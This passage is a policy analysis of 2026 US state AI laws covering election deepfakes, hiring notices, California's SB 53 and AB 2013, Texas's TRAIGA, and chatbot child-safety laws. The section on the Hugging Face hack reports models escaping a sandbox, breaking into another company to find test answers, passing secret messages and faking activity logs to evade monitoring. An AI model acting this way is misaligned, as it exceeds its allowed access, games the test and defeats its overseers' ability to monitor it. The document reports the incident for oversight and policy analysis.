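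Oregon's own law on labeling AI in election advertising had a more contested test in July 2026. After a complaint, the secretary of state opened an investigation into advertisements by Jonathan Lockwood, who had lost a congressional primary. One showed Representative Janelle Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek with glowing red eyes, chasing frightened children, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026). Nevada's law would probably not apply to that picture, since reasonable viewers would not take it for a real event.

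### California's rules on bots, AI content and political advertisements

California divides disclosure among several laws. Since 2019, its bot law, SB 1001, has prohibited using an automated online account to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who discloses the bot avoids liability. The law applies to private companies, which Texas's section 552.051 mostly does not cover, but only if they intend to mislead. For example, a mattress company could violate SB 1001 if its chatbot pretends to be a saleswoman called Emma. Texas would require a city to disclose a chatbot that answers questions about trash collection, but that chatbot could not violate SB 1001. SB 243 separately requires companion chatbots to give reminders.

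SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, covers companies that make generative AI systems with more than one million monthly users. Its start date was postponed to August 2, 2026. These companies must offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether their system made or altered an image, video or recording. They must give users the option of adding a visible label, and they must embed a hidden label that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. The act does not cover text.

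Hidden labels solve part of Nevada's problem with anonymous posts, because the software adds them whether or not the user wants to disclose the use of AI. They could show which company's system made an image. But they don't identify the person who typed the request, and a determined user can choose a small or foreign tool that adds no label. Voters also won't see a hidden label unless they or the platform check for it.

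AB 2355 requires committees to label political advertisements with the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence," according to WashU Law. This label names the technology, whereas Nevada's wording indicates only that something "has been manipulated." Nevada's label is a stronger warning about a faked speech, but it also makes a trivial change sound worse.

A federal judge has struck down two other California laws on election deepfakes in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case brought by the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris. In August 2025, the judge ruled that AB 2839, which prohibited distributing certain deceptive AI content near elections, violated the First Amendment. The judge also found that AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. The rulings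 did not concern AB 2355.

The law firm Wiley, in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, attributes the defeat of the California and Hawaii laws to their lack of exemptions for satire. California's AB 2839 did allow parody, but only with a label in letters so large that it could fill the screen. Nevada's rule is less intrusive, since it bans nothing and sets no letter size. Its weak point is also its satire exception, because a satirical ad that isn't "entertainment" may still need a label that spoils the joke.

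### Whether notices and labels help

New York City offers the best evidence on hiring notices. Under its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that must have a hiring tool audited for bias must also publish the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for these disclosures at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13 (about 3%).

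The other 97% did not necessarily break the law. Many may have used no such tool, and the law covers only tools that play a large part in a decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies, so an outsider who finds no notice can't tell why it is missing. The investigators also found that existing notices were often hard for job seekers to find and use.

The Illinois draft rules would have given employers less discretion over whether to disclose AI use, because "influences or facilitates" is a much lower threshold. But without those rules, Illinois has a problem similar to New York's, because nobody outside the company can see how large a role AI plays.

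Official enforcement in New York has not made up for this. The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the city agency in charge had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints works badly when the violation is a failure to tell people something, because those people don't know they have anything to complain about. TRAIGA's complaint-based investigations have the same weakness.

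Notice can change how applicants behave. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed that AI was assessing them emphasized their analytical qualities and played down their intuition and emotions. Applicants may therefore guess, perhaps wrongly, which qualities the software scores highly, and an employer looking for an empathetic nurse could receive less useful applications. This is an argument for notices that explain what the tool measures, as the Illinois draft would have required, instead of only stating that the employer uses AI.

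Experiments on content labels have produced mixed results. For *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered participants' ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false, and even when a human had written it. The effect was about a third as strong as that of labeling a headline false.

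For election advertising, this suggests that a label hurts an honest campaign that used AI for a harmless background image, but only slightly reduces belief in a lie. Nevada's definition limits the harm to honest campaigns by not requiring labels on unrealistic or unimportant changes. Its word "manipulated" may also have an effect closer to that of "false" than "AI-generated" does, although Altay and Gilardi did not test that wording.

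Labels seem to matter less when the message is an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, yet the labels made no significant difference to persuasion. This doesn't necessarily mean the labels failed, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. The force of a deepfake, however, depends on the viewer believing that the event happened.

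Even then, a warning may not be enough. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants fake videos of people admitting to crimes or other wrongdoing. Many participants who were warned still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. The three experiments were small, with fewer than 300 participants each, and none tested a campaign advertisement, but they cast doubt on AB 73's assumption that voters will discount a fake once they know about it. The law lets Nevada candidates sue only when the label is missing, so they can't use it to stop a convincing deepfake that is properly labeled.

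## What AI developers must publish or report

The notices and labels in Texas, Illinois and Nevada disclose that someone is using AI, but almost nothing about how a developer built a model or what it knows about the model's dangers. California requires developers to publish or report some of that information in advance, under SB 53 for catastrophic risks and AB 2013 for training data. In Texas, a developer can release a model of any size without filing anything, and the attorney general can ask about it under TRAIGA only after a complaint.

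### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of SB 53's duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. In the text that AGORA reproduces, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

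- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out some harms that many people would call catastrophic. If a chatbot encouraged 60 users to kill themselves over a year, the deaths would not count because they would not come from a single incident. A fall in share prices, however large, does not count as property damage. Developers can also disregard the risk from information that is already public in much the same form.

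### SB 53's duties, step by step

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The act sets no minimum standard for any of these, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out, but a company that doesn't follow its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million.

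The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses, languages, types of output and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put this information in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

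Because some dangers arise before release, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act recognizes four kinds of incident:

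- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

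Members of the public can also report incidents through the state's online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The reports are exempt from public records requests. Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, mainly "covered employees," whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act, and may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a fired employee shows that a protected report contributed to the firing,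 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for these protections. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties is probably not a covered employee. The engineer can still report a violation of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, which the act leaves intact, but has less protection when reporting a serious danger that breaks no law.

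### Training data under AB 2013

AB 2013 applies to generative AI developers of any size. Its main requirement, according to a legislative digest published by the nonprofit news organization CalMatters, is that a developer that makes a generative AI system publicly available to Californians must post documentation about its training data on its website. This includes systems released since January 1, 2022.

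The documentation must state, among other things, whether the data include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes how, after industry objections, legislators weakened the bill by replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and letting developers give the number of data points as a general range.

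OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all posted disclosures. OpenAI's is short and lists broad sources, such as public data, data from partners and information from users. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, acknowledging that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the statute. An illustrator cannot find out from any of the three disclosures whether a company trained on her drawings.

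AB 2013 gives companies little reason to be more specific. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a company openly disclosed that it used copyrighted books, it could help authors bring a much more expensive lawsuit. xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

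### What California has learned in 2026

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. So far, outsiders have done much of the checking.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks, including some that predate SB 53. Companies had published accounts of what they changed for eight of the twelve revisions. These accounts did not clearly identify 252 of the 392 material changes in those eight revisions (64%), omitting 118 and mentioning 134 only in general terms. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated the commitment.

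The 64% figure is approximate. Zhu used language models to help classify the changes, and no one else independently checked the results. The models' classifications often differed on whether a company had announced a change clearly or only vaguely, but were much more consistent on whether a change strengthened or weakened a commitment.

Zhu found no explanation from xAI of any of four revisions to its framework. In the latest, dated June 30, 2026, xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a test with a general statement about acceptable risk. If that was a material modification, SB 53 required xAI to publish a justification. The act does not define "material modification", so xAI could argue that the framework as a whole had not materially changed.

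A company that publishes a justification for changing its framework has to explain why it made the changes but not list them, so readers may not be able to tell what changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list, which companies could easily provide by publishing a marked-up copy. Old versions need to stay online too. Anthropic lists the changes to the compliance framework it first issued in December 2025, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list.

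#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

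In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests had not shown that ability, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous." The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

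This dispute shows a weakness in holding companies to promises they write themselves. Violations of a precise framework are easier to spot, so SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague ones. The ban on misleading statements helps only a little, because it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

#### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had switched off their usual safety filters. The models exploited a flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the test answers.

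A Cal OES official told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody reported deaths, injuries or anything close to $1 billion in damage, so the hack clearly does not fit three of the four kinds of incident.

The deception category is harder to rule out. The act's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion does not apply, although KQED describes the act as excluding this kind of evaluation. Later in August, investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a report on the incident. According to Mission Local, they found that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI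 could reply that cheating on a test did not show a materially greater risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage.

If Cal OES is right, the public knows about the hack only because the two companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to 18 days of activity, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

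Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many companies have filed them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a stricter bill he vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026). On November 18, the state announced its next steps toward mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California,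 2026).

### What Texas can ask for

Other states also had to ask for information after the hack. A coalition of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter demanding transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Texas wrote this practice of asking for information into TRAIGA, where Section 552.103(b) lists eight kinds of information that a civil investigative demand may cover. The table compares this list with the closest items that California requires developers to publish.

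| What Texas may request | Closest California publication |
|---|---|
| The system's purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits | Intended uses, in the SB 53 transparency report |
| The type of data used to program or train it | AB 2013 documentation |
| The categories of data it processes as inputs | None |
| The outputs it produces | Types of output, in the transparency report |
| Any metrics for evaluating its performance | Results of catastrophic risk assessments (large developers only) |
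| Its known limitations | None, except as part of those assessments |
| Monitoring after deployment and safeguards for users | Safeguards against catastrophic risk, in the safety framework (large developers only) |
| Other relevant documents reasonably necessary to the investigation | None |

The Texas list is broader in one way, since it applies to a landlord's tenant-screening tool as well as to a frontier model. For several items the state may ask only for a "high-level description," but under the last item it may seek internal documents if it can show it needs them. The company gives its answers to the attorney general, so customers and researchers may never see them.

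TRAIGA does not require a company to write any of this down before a demand arrives. A cautious company may do so anyway, because its intent will often be the main issue in a Texas case. If a design document explained before release why the company built a feature, it is more convincing than an explanation written after a complaint. Testing records can also support the act's defense for companies that discover their own violations.

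Businesses that buy AI may also need these documents to answer questions from the attorney general. For example, if a tenant complains about a landlord who uses an AI screening tool, the attorney general can ask the landlord what data the tool was trained on. The landlord probably won't know unless the vendor has supplied a description.

Listing a product's known limitations also carries a risk. Texas could use the list to help show, under its deceptive practices law, that the company advertised the product as safe while knowing otherwise, though the list does not prove that the company wanted to cause harm. A company that keeps such a list should check its advertising against it.

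### Two releases on January 2, 2026

Suppose a large laboratory and a ten-person startup in Chicago each release a chatbot across the United States on January 2, 2026. The laboratory had $3 billion in revenue in 2025 and trained its model with five times SB 53's computing-power threshold. The startup trained its own model with a thousandth of that threshold.

| | Large laboratory | Ten-person startup |
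|---|---|---|
| Sacramento | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a transparency report with risk summaries by January 2; post training-data documentation; send Cal OES summaries of internal-use assessments; report critical safety incidents; protect whistleblowers | Post training-data documentation |
| Austin | Nothing in advance; answer a civil investigative demand if one comes | The same |
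| Springfield | Nothing about the model | The same |

If the laboratory had released its model on December 31, it would not have needed a transparency report until it released a new or substantially modified model, but it would still have needed a framework on January 1.

If the startup had trained a model above the threshold, it would have had to publish a short transparency report and report incidents. But SB 53's penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not have used it to fine the startup for failing to publish or report.

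Both companies may have to tell their Illinois workers when they use AI in employment decisions, but that duty is unrelated to the chatbots they sell. The gap between California and Illinois law is shrinking, however. By October 2026 Illinois had enacted its own law on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

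### Whether the other January laws address catastrophic risk

Of the state AI laws that took effect in January 2026, only California's require a company to prepare for a catastrophe. The Texas act is broader than the other states' laws, which deal with subjects such as hiring and campaign material. None of the laws outside California requires a developer to consider whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

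Among the other laws, the Texas ban on AI meant to encourage violence or crime (section 552.052) can apply to catastrophic risks because it sets no upper limit on the harm it covers. For example, a group that built a chatbot to recruit people for a poison gas attack would violate it. But the attorney general would have to give the group 60 days' notice before suing, so the police would need to rely on criminal law instead.

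Section 552.052 does not cover the dangers that most concerned California's legislators. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent because its safeguards failed, its developer did not aim for that result. If a model attacks a power grid on its own, it may not have encouraged any "person" to do anything.

TRAIGA gives companies an indirect reason to think about such dangers. A company that finds a violation through an internal review has a defense if it substantially complies with a recognized risk management framework, such as the federal government's profile for generative AI. That profile includes chemical and biological weapons among its risks, but Texas does not require companies to follow it.

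## Chatbots that endanger children and AI-made sexual images

SB 53's definition of catastrophe doesn't cover chatbots that harm children one at a time, but three other laws that took effect in January 2026 address that harm directly. New Hampshire's law depends on what the operator knows, Texas bans one kind of sexual chatbot, and California requires safeguards before any harm occurs.

### New Hampshire: what the operator knows

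HB 143 adds a chatbot offense to the crime of endangering the welfare of a child. Under the final text in the New Hampshire General Court's *HB143 (2025) Detail* (2025), a chatbot's owner or operator must know, "at the time that they direct the communication to the child," that the intent behind it is "to facilitate, encourage, offer, solicit, or recommend" dangerous conduct. The conduct must be something for the child to do "imminently," and the law lists five kinds:

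- sexually explicit conduct;
- producing, or taking part in producing, images of such conduct;
- illegal use of drugs or alcohol;
- self-harm or suicide;
- a violent crime against another person.

An operator commits this offense only if it knows of the intent behind a particular communication when that communication is sent. Knowing that its chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm is not enough. Short summaries describe the offense as knowingly encouraging dangerous conduct, which makes the ban sound stricter than it is.

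That test is hard to apply to software, because nobody at the company reads a reply before the child does. The statute is also unclear about whose intent the operator has to know about. If it means the operator's own intent, the knowledge requirement adds nothing, since people know what they intend. Courts do not treat software as having intentions. If a company had instructed its chatbot to play a dealer who offers teenagers drugs, a prosecutor might argue that the chatbot had the intent, but a judge would more likely take the instruction as evidence of the company's intent.

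The wording fits best when the intent belongs to a third party. Suppose a platform lets users design characters, and a man designs one to talk teenagers into sending nude photographs. If a moderator reads a complaint, sees what the character is for and leaves it running, the platform arguably knows the intent behind the character's messages. It might still avoid liability, because HB 143 exempts cloud, telecommunications and information services when they carry content that another person created. The platform would argue that the man created the character, and the prosecutor would respond that the platform's own model wrote the messages.

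The word "imminently" narrows the law further. The law could cover a chatbot that urges a girl to cut herself tonight, but probably not one that spends months persuading her that self-harm is normal. Legislators may have taken the word from the Supreme Court's test for when a state can punish incitement. HB 143 does not require age checks, and an operator could argue that the law applies only if it knows the user is a child.

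The New Hampshire House passed an early version of the bill 368 to 4 in March 2025. The Senate then added four amendments, and negotiators from both chambers settled on a final text, which the House approved in June by only 200 to 166. The official docket does not record why so many members changed their votes.

### Texas: chatbots that imitate a child

Section 552.057 of TRAIGA, a Texas law, has one provision on images and one on conversations. The conversation provision forbids anyone to "intentionally develop or distribute" an AI system that holds text conversations simulating or describing sexual conduct "while impersonating or imitating a child younger than 18 years of age."

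The ban depends on the character's age, not the user's. It covers a bot that plays a 12-year-old for adult customers, but not one that plays a 25-year-old man and talks about sex with a real 12-year-old, which many parents would fear more.

It is unclear what the word "intentionally" covers. Grammatically, it could apply only to developing or distributing the system, which every chatbot company does on purpose. A company would then violate the ban if one user tricked its chatbot into playing a child in a sexual scene. But a court would probably require that the company also intended the sexual conversations, because TRAIGA's other bans depend on the defendant's purpose and the act protects defendants when someone else misuses their system.

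Still, this ban is harder to avoid than the one on images, because legislators left out the word "sole." A company whose role-play app includes one sexualized child character cannot defend itself by showing that the app's thousand other characters are ordinary.

The ban has no exceptions for useful systems. Its wording covers a program that trains social workers by playing a child who describes sexual abuse, as well as a decoy that police run to catch adults who approach children online. An attorney general is unlikely to sue over either, but legislators could have exempted both in one sentence. The ban also mentions only text, so a company could argue that it does not apply to a voice version of the same bot.

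### California: safeguards before the harm

SB 243 puts duties on the operators of companion chatbots whether or not anyone intends harm. Under the California Legislature's text, an operator must do the following for all users:

- state clearly that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled;
- maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service;
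- publish details of that protocol on its website;
- warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are interacting with AI. At least every three hours, it must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. And it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct.

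Starting July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data. The numbers will be hard to interpret because a high count could mean that many users are in distress or that the company's software detects it well.

The duties toward minors are modest. A child who talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes every night never sees the three-hour reminder. The limits on sexual content do not clearly cover a written sexual role-play with a 13-year-old if the chatbot produces no pictures and does not tell her to do anything.

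These duties, like New Hampshire's law, raise the question of what counts as an operator's knowledge, though in a different form. If a girl types that she is in eighth grade, the software processes the sentence but no employee reads it, so the operator may say it does not know her age. A later bill, SB 300, would have treated operators as knowing a user's age if they could reasonably infer it from the user's behavior or other information, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). An Assembly member had the bill moved to the inactive file on August 30, 2026, when it was close to passage.

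### One failed safeguard under three laws

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a general-purpose chatbot that she wants to hurt herself, and it tells her how, despite the maker's crisis protocol. In the maker's tests, the chatbot gave such advice in about 1 of every 1,000 conversations about self-harm. If users have 200,000 of these conversations in a month, the maker can expect about 200 failures but won't know in advance which conversations they will occur in.

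The maker has almost certainly not violated New Hampshire's law. It knew how often its assistant failed, but it did not know that anyone intended this reply to encourage self-harm, because nobody did. A higher failure rate would not change that in principle, although a prosecutor might use a very high one as evidence of the company's intent. The maker would also argue that a general assistant is not a service whose "sole purpose" is open-ended conversation.

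Texas's section 552.057 does not apply because the conversation was not sexual and the chatbot was not imitating a child. The state's separate ban on encouraging self-harm applies only if the maker aimed to encourage it, which this maker did not.

Only California's law gives the family a serious claim. Its duty to have a protocol protects all users, so it does not matter whether the maker knew the girl's age. The maker would argue that it maintained a protocol, as the law required, and that no protocol works every time. The family would reply that a protocol the maker knew to be faulty was not one "for preventing" such content, especially if the maker could have fixed it.

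If the chatbot showed the girl no hotline referral, the maker probably broke the law, because a referral is the one measure SB 243 expressly requires in this situation. If the chatbot showed the referral and then gave the advice anyway, the family's case is weaker. The maker could also deny that its product is a companion chatbot, but that would be hard to argue for a general assistant that remembers users and chats warmly with them.

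New Hampshire's standard makes sense for a crime, because a company that honestly tried to protect children should not become a criminal when its software rarely fails. But the standard covers only operators so malicious that older laws against soliciting children would probably cover many of them too. It does not cover accidents, which are the more likely way for an ordinary company's product to hurt a child.

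California's approach suits that problem better, although SB 243 is undemanding. An operator can do much of what the act requires by writing a mediocre protocol and posting it online.

### The chatbot laws of 2026

Other states have followed California. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists eleven states that had laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026, and a twelfth law that was awaiting the signature of Hawaii's governor. All twelve laws require a short set of protections for everyone, typically disclosure that the chatbot is AI and controls on self-harm content, and add further protections for minors. California's SB 243 has the same structure. *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (MultiState, 2026) counts twelve enacted laws, excluding Hawaii's, but names the same eleven states. New Hampshire is on neither list, and its law is structured very differently.

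The new laws differ most in which chatbots they cover. Those in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any publicly available AI service that mainly simulates human conversation, even if it is not a companion chatbot. Idaho's law closely follows Nebraska's bill, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). WashU Law lists July 1, 2027 as the effective date of both.

Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 take effect on January 1, 2027. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares both with California's SB 243. The table adds Adam's Law, which California enacted in September 2026 to replace part of SB 243.

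| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 | California Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When duties toward minors apply | Operator knows the user is a minor | Operator knows or has reason to believe it | Operator knows it, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Operator must determine users' ages or give everyone a child's protections |
| Reminders to minors that the chatbot is AI | Every three hours | Every three hours | Every hour | "Periodically" in long conversations |
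| Emotional manipulation of minors | No rule | Operator must try to prevent, for example, guilt-inducing messages when a user wants to leave | Operator must try to prevent techniques that prolong an emotional relationship | Operator must try to prevent simulated romance, excessive flattery and encouraging emotional reliance |
| Time limits for minors | None | None | None | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |

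Oregon also addresses part of the hard case above. Chatbot operators there must use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. A company that shows a hotline number and then lets the conversation continue as before would have trouble meeting that requirement.

#### Adam's Law

Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill.

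From July 1, 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. If they let children use it, they must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, drinking, drug use or violence, and from engaging in obscene material with a child. These harms largely match the five in New Hampshire's law, but operators have a duty to prevent them even if nobody intends them.

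This would change the outcome of the hard case. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must take measures that "reasonably mitigate any child safety risk" it identifies. In California, the maker would therefore have to act on the test results that did not help a prosecutor in New Hampshire. If it released the chatbot without trying to reduce the failure rate, it would clearly be in violation.

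When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or it can give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents to such threats, but the act makes that one of two options. If an operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable.

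Adam's Law also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors but sets no date for the deletion, so the deletion should take effect by default on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacement duties start. During those six months, California operators apparently will not have to remind children to take breaks or meet SB 243's limits on sexual content, though they must still have a suicide protocol. Companies would gain little by removing these safeguards, because Oregon and Washington will require similar ones from January 2027.

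#### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York has gone further in regulating how chatbots talk to children. On October 28, 2026, Governor Hochul signed a law that defines a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" and bans them for users under 18 from January 1 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, a chatbot may not suggest to a child that it has emotions, use flattery, or encourage secrecy.

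Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." For example, a chatbot that tells a child "great question" has arguably flattered her. California's version partly avoids this problem because it covers only praise that is excessive for the context.

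### AI-made sexual images

Section 552.057 of TRAIGA forbids anyone to develop or distribute an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing, helping to produce or distributing child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes that the Texas Penal Code prohibits. The Penal Code already punishes people who make such images, and TRAIGA adds a ban aimed at those who supply the tool.

#### "Sole intent" and two kinds of image software

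A general image generator does not violate this ban, even if its maker knows that thousands of users are making fake nudes of classmates and does nothing about it. The maker intends the tool to draw landscapes, logos and birthday cards, so producing illegal images cannot be the sole intent.

Senator Padilla's office said in a press release that California was investigating xAI's chatbot, Grok, over sexualized deepfakes of women and underage girls. Texas's "sole intent" ban would be nearly useless against Grok, which also answers questions and does much else. Texas could try to show that an image feature with looser rules was a separate AI system, but that feature would presumably have some lawful uses too.

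Even the developer of a "nudify" app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude, could argue that it did not have the sole intent of producing illegal pictures. The deepfake crime depends on a lack of consent, and some users might upload pictures of themselves or of a willing partner. The developer could say that it intended to produce nude pictures, some of which would be legal.

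The state would respond by pointing to how the app works and how the developer sells it. If advertisements promise to undress "any girl you know" and the app accepts pictures copied from social media, a court could easily conclude that the claim about consenting users is a pretense. A checkbox where users confirm that they have consent should not help much if the developer never verifies it. The developer could not rely on consent for pictures of children, but it would say that it did not build the app for such pictures.

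A careful developer would have a better chance, because it could add a feature for trying on swimsuits, advertise that instead, and claim a lawful second purpose. The state would then have to prove that the feature was a cover. The second purpose would not matter if legislators had used "intentionally" here, as they did in the provision on conversations.

#### Oregon: the person who shares the picture

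Oregon's HB 2299 covers people who share fake intimate images. The Oregon District Attorneys Association told legislators that it was "ambiguous" whether the old definition in the state's intimate-image law covered digitally altered images (The Wahkiakum County Eagle, 2025). Kristi George campaigned for the change after living in fear for years over manipulated pictures of herself and her daughter, according to Salem Reporter's *Keizer woman champions new state law after web harassment* (2025). The bill passed the House 56 to 0 and the Senate 30 to 0.

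The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Amendments to House Bill 2299* (2025) made the crime cover any "digitally created, manipulated or altered depiction that is reasonably realistic." The wording does not mention AI, so it also covers a convincing fake made by hand with editing software. A cartoon would usually not be covered.

The rest of the crime stayed the same. A prosecutor must still prove that the defendant knowingly disclosed the image, intended to harass, humiliate or injure the person it shows, and knew or had reason to know that the person did not consent. The disclosure must also have actually harassed, humiliated or injured the victim, and it must be one that would do so to a reasonable person. A second conviction is a felony.

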